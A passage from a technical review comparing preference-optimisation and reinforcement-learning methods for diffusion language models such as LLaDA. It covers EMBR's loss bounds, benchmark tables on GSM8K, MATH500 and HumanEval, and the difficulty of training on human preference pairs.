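The answers can come from any source, so a stored dataset is enough. Fisch and colleagues applied the same principle to autoregressive models by matching differences in implicit reward to those of an explicit reward model.

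This loss contains all four of DPO's log-likelihoods, so EMBR does not avoid the ratio. EMBR-C replaces them with ELBOs. A third version, EMBR-U, uses a lower and an upper bound for each, computes the smallest and largest values the bracket could take, and minimises the larger of their squares. The true loss can't exceed this value if the bounds hold. Suppose the policy is already optimal and every bound is 1 away from the true value. The bracket could then lie anywhere from −4 to 4, so the loss is 16 instead of 0. Making the policy's own bounds exact would reduce it to 4, so the loss also penalises a wide gap between the bounds. In practice the estimate of the upper bound is biased, as in SPG, so the guarantee is only approximate.

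Shankar tested EMBR on LLaDA-8B. In online training with 256-token answers, EMBR-U scored 83.1% on GSM8K and 37.1% on MATH500, while d1 scored 81.1% and 38.6%. The offline test includes the only direct comparison between any of these four methods and ELBO-based DPO.

| Test, after offline training | DPO with ELBOs | EMBR-E | EMBR-C | EMBR-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.2 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 68.5 |
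| MATH500 | 31.6 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| HumanEval | 35.1 | 36.3 | 35.0 | 39.8 |

EMBR-U beat DPO by 5 to 10 points, but the baseline is suspiciously weak. The untrained model scored between 68.7% and 78.2% on GSM8K, depending on the length of its answers, and every method in the table lowered that score. The dataset consisted of answers that d1 had produced during its own training, with their computed rewards. EMBR used the size of each difference in reward, which DPO does not. Shankar also lists variance-reduced preference optimisation at 63.9% on GSM8K and credits the figure to *LLaDA 1.5*, whose final model scored 83.3%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method a developer should use.

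### Can they learn from preference pairs?

None of the four papers trains on human preference labels alone.

| Method | What it estimates | Reward for each answer | New answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with ELBOs | Four ELBOs per pair | No | No |
| GDSD | Predictions of two or three models under random masks | Yes | Yes |
| wd1 | One approximate likelihood per answer | Yes | Yes |
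| LFPO | Token predictions along the denoising path | Yes | Yes |
| EMBR | Four log-likelihoods per pair | Yes | Optional |

Labels could be turned into rewards by giving every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0. With $\psi = 1$, wd1 would then raise the preferred answer's log-probability and lower the rejected one's, with fixed weights of 0.46 and −0.46. On a stored dataset, this is unlikelihood training, which Rafailov and colleagues found generally produces meaningless output. Sampling new answers partly prevents this, because an answer that has become unlikely stops appearing and training stops pushing it down. In DPO, the ratio to the reference policy provides this protection, so a method that drops the ratio needs another way to limit the updates.

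EMBR would still have a finite target to limit training. If the difference in reward is fixed at 1/2 for every pair, the EMBR-C loss is exactly the IPO loss, which still requires estimating all of the log-ratios. GDSD would also have a finite target for each masked text, so it looks like the most promising basis for a version that learns from stored pairs without computing the likelihood of whole answers. Tang, Jiang and colleagues didn't test such a version.

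The established alternative is to fit an explicit reward model to the preference pairs first. The reward model scores only finished answers, so it can be an ordinary autoregressive network, and the diffusion model's intractable likelihood doesn't affect it. This approach brings back the first stage of RLHF and most of the sampling that DPO removed. DPO saves a lot of computation with autoregressive models because their likelihoods are quick to compute, but it saves less with diffusion models, so a separate reward model is easier to justify for them.

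### From puzzles to human preferences

The rewards in these experiments came mostly from programs. For Sudoku, the reward was the share of empty cells filled in correctly. For Countdown, it was 1 for reaching the target and 0.1 for using the right numbers without reaching it. For code, it was the share of tests passed. Programs like these remain reliable however far the policy moves, whereas a learned reward model needs a KL penalty because it does not.

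The new methods have mostly run with little or no such penalty. The wd1 experiments set it to zero, GDSD's coefficient ranged from 0.0001 to 0.05, and LFPO updates its older copy as the policy changes. A strong penalty could be restored, which in wd1 would mean drawing answers from a blend of the older and reference policies, with both networks running during generation. Nobody has shown that the gains would persist with a strong penalty. Kang and colleagues state that LFPO is built for checkable rewards and doesn't extend easily to models of human preference. It also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

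The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) lists credit assignment alongside likelihood estimation as a central obstacle to training these models on feedback. All four methods use one reward for the whole answer. A single reward may be enough when an answer is simply right or wrong, but for a chat reply it is as coarse as DPO's single label.

DARE offers a rough comparison between preference training and reinforcement learning on LLaDA. It includes none of the four methods above.

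| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 34.6 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 16.8 |
| ELBO-based DPO (VRPO) | 81.9 | 35.8 | 52.4 | 42.8 | 21.5 |
| Coupled-GRPO | 85.3 | 41.0 | 45.1 | 38.1 | 77.9 |
| SPG | 83.5 | 40.6 | 48.8 | 41.9 | 10.1 |

Reinforcement learning scored clearly higher on mathematics, where it had trained on the same kinds of problem, and Coupled-GRPO scored much higher on Countdown. ELBO-based DPO scored higher on both programming tests. Its scores there match LLaDA 1.5's published scores to the decimal, so they probably describe that model, which was trained on general preference pairs rather than on these tasks. Coupled-GRPO trained on 16,000 programming problems but scored slightly below the original model on HumanEval. Training with checkable rewards seems to work very well for the task being checked, but less dependably even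 for a closely related one. Its effect on open-ended requests remains untested, because neither DARE nor any of the four papers reports a chat benchmark or a human evaluation.
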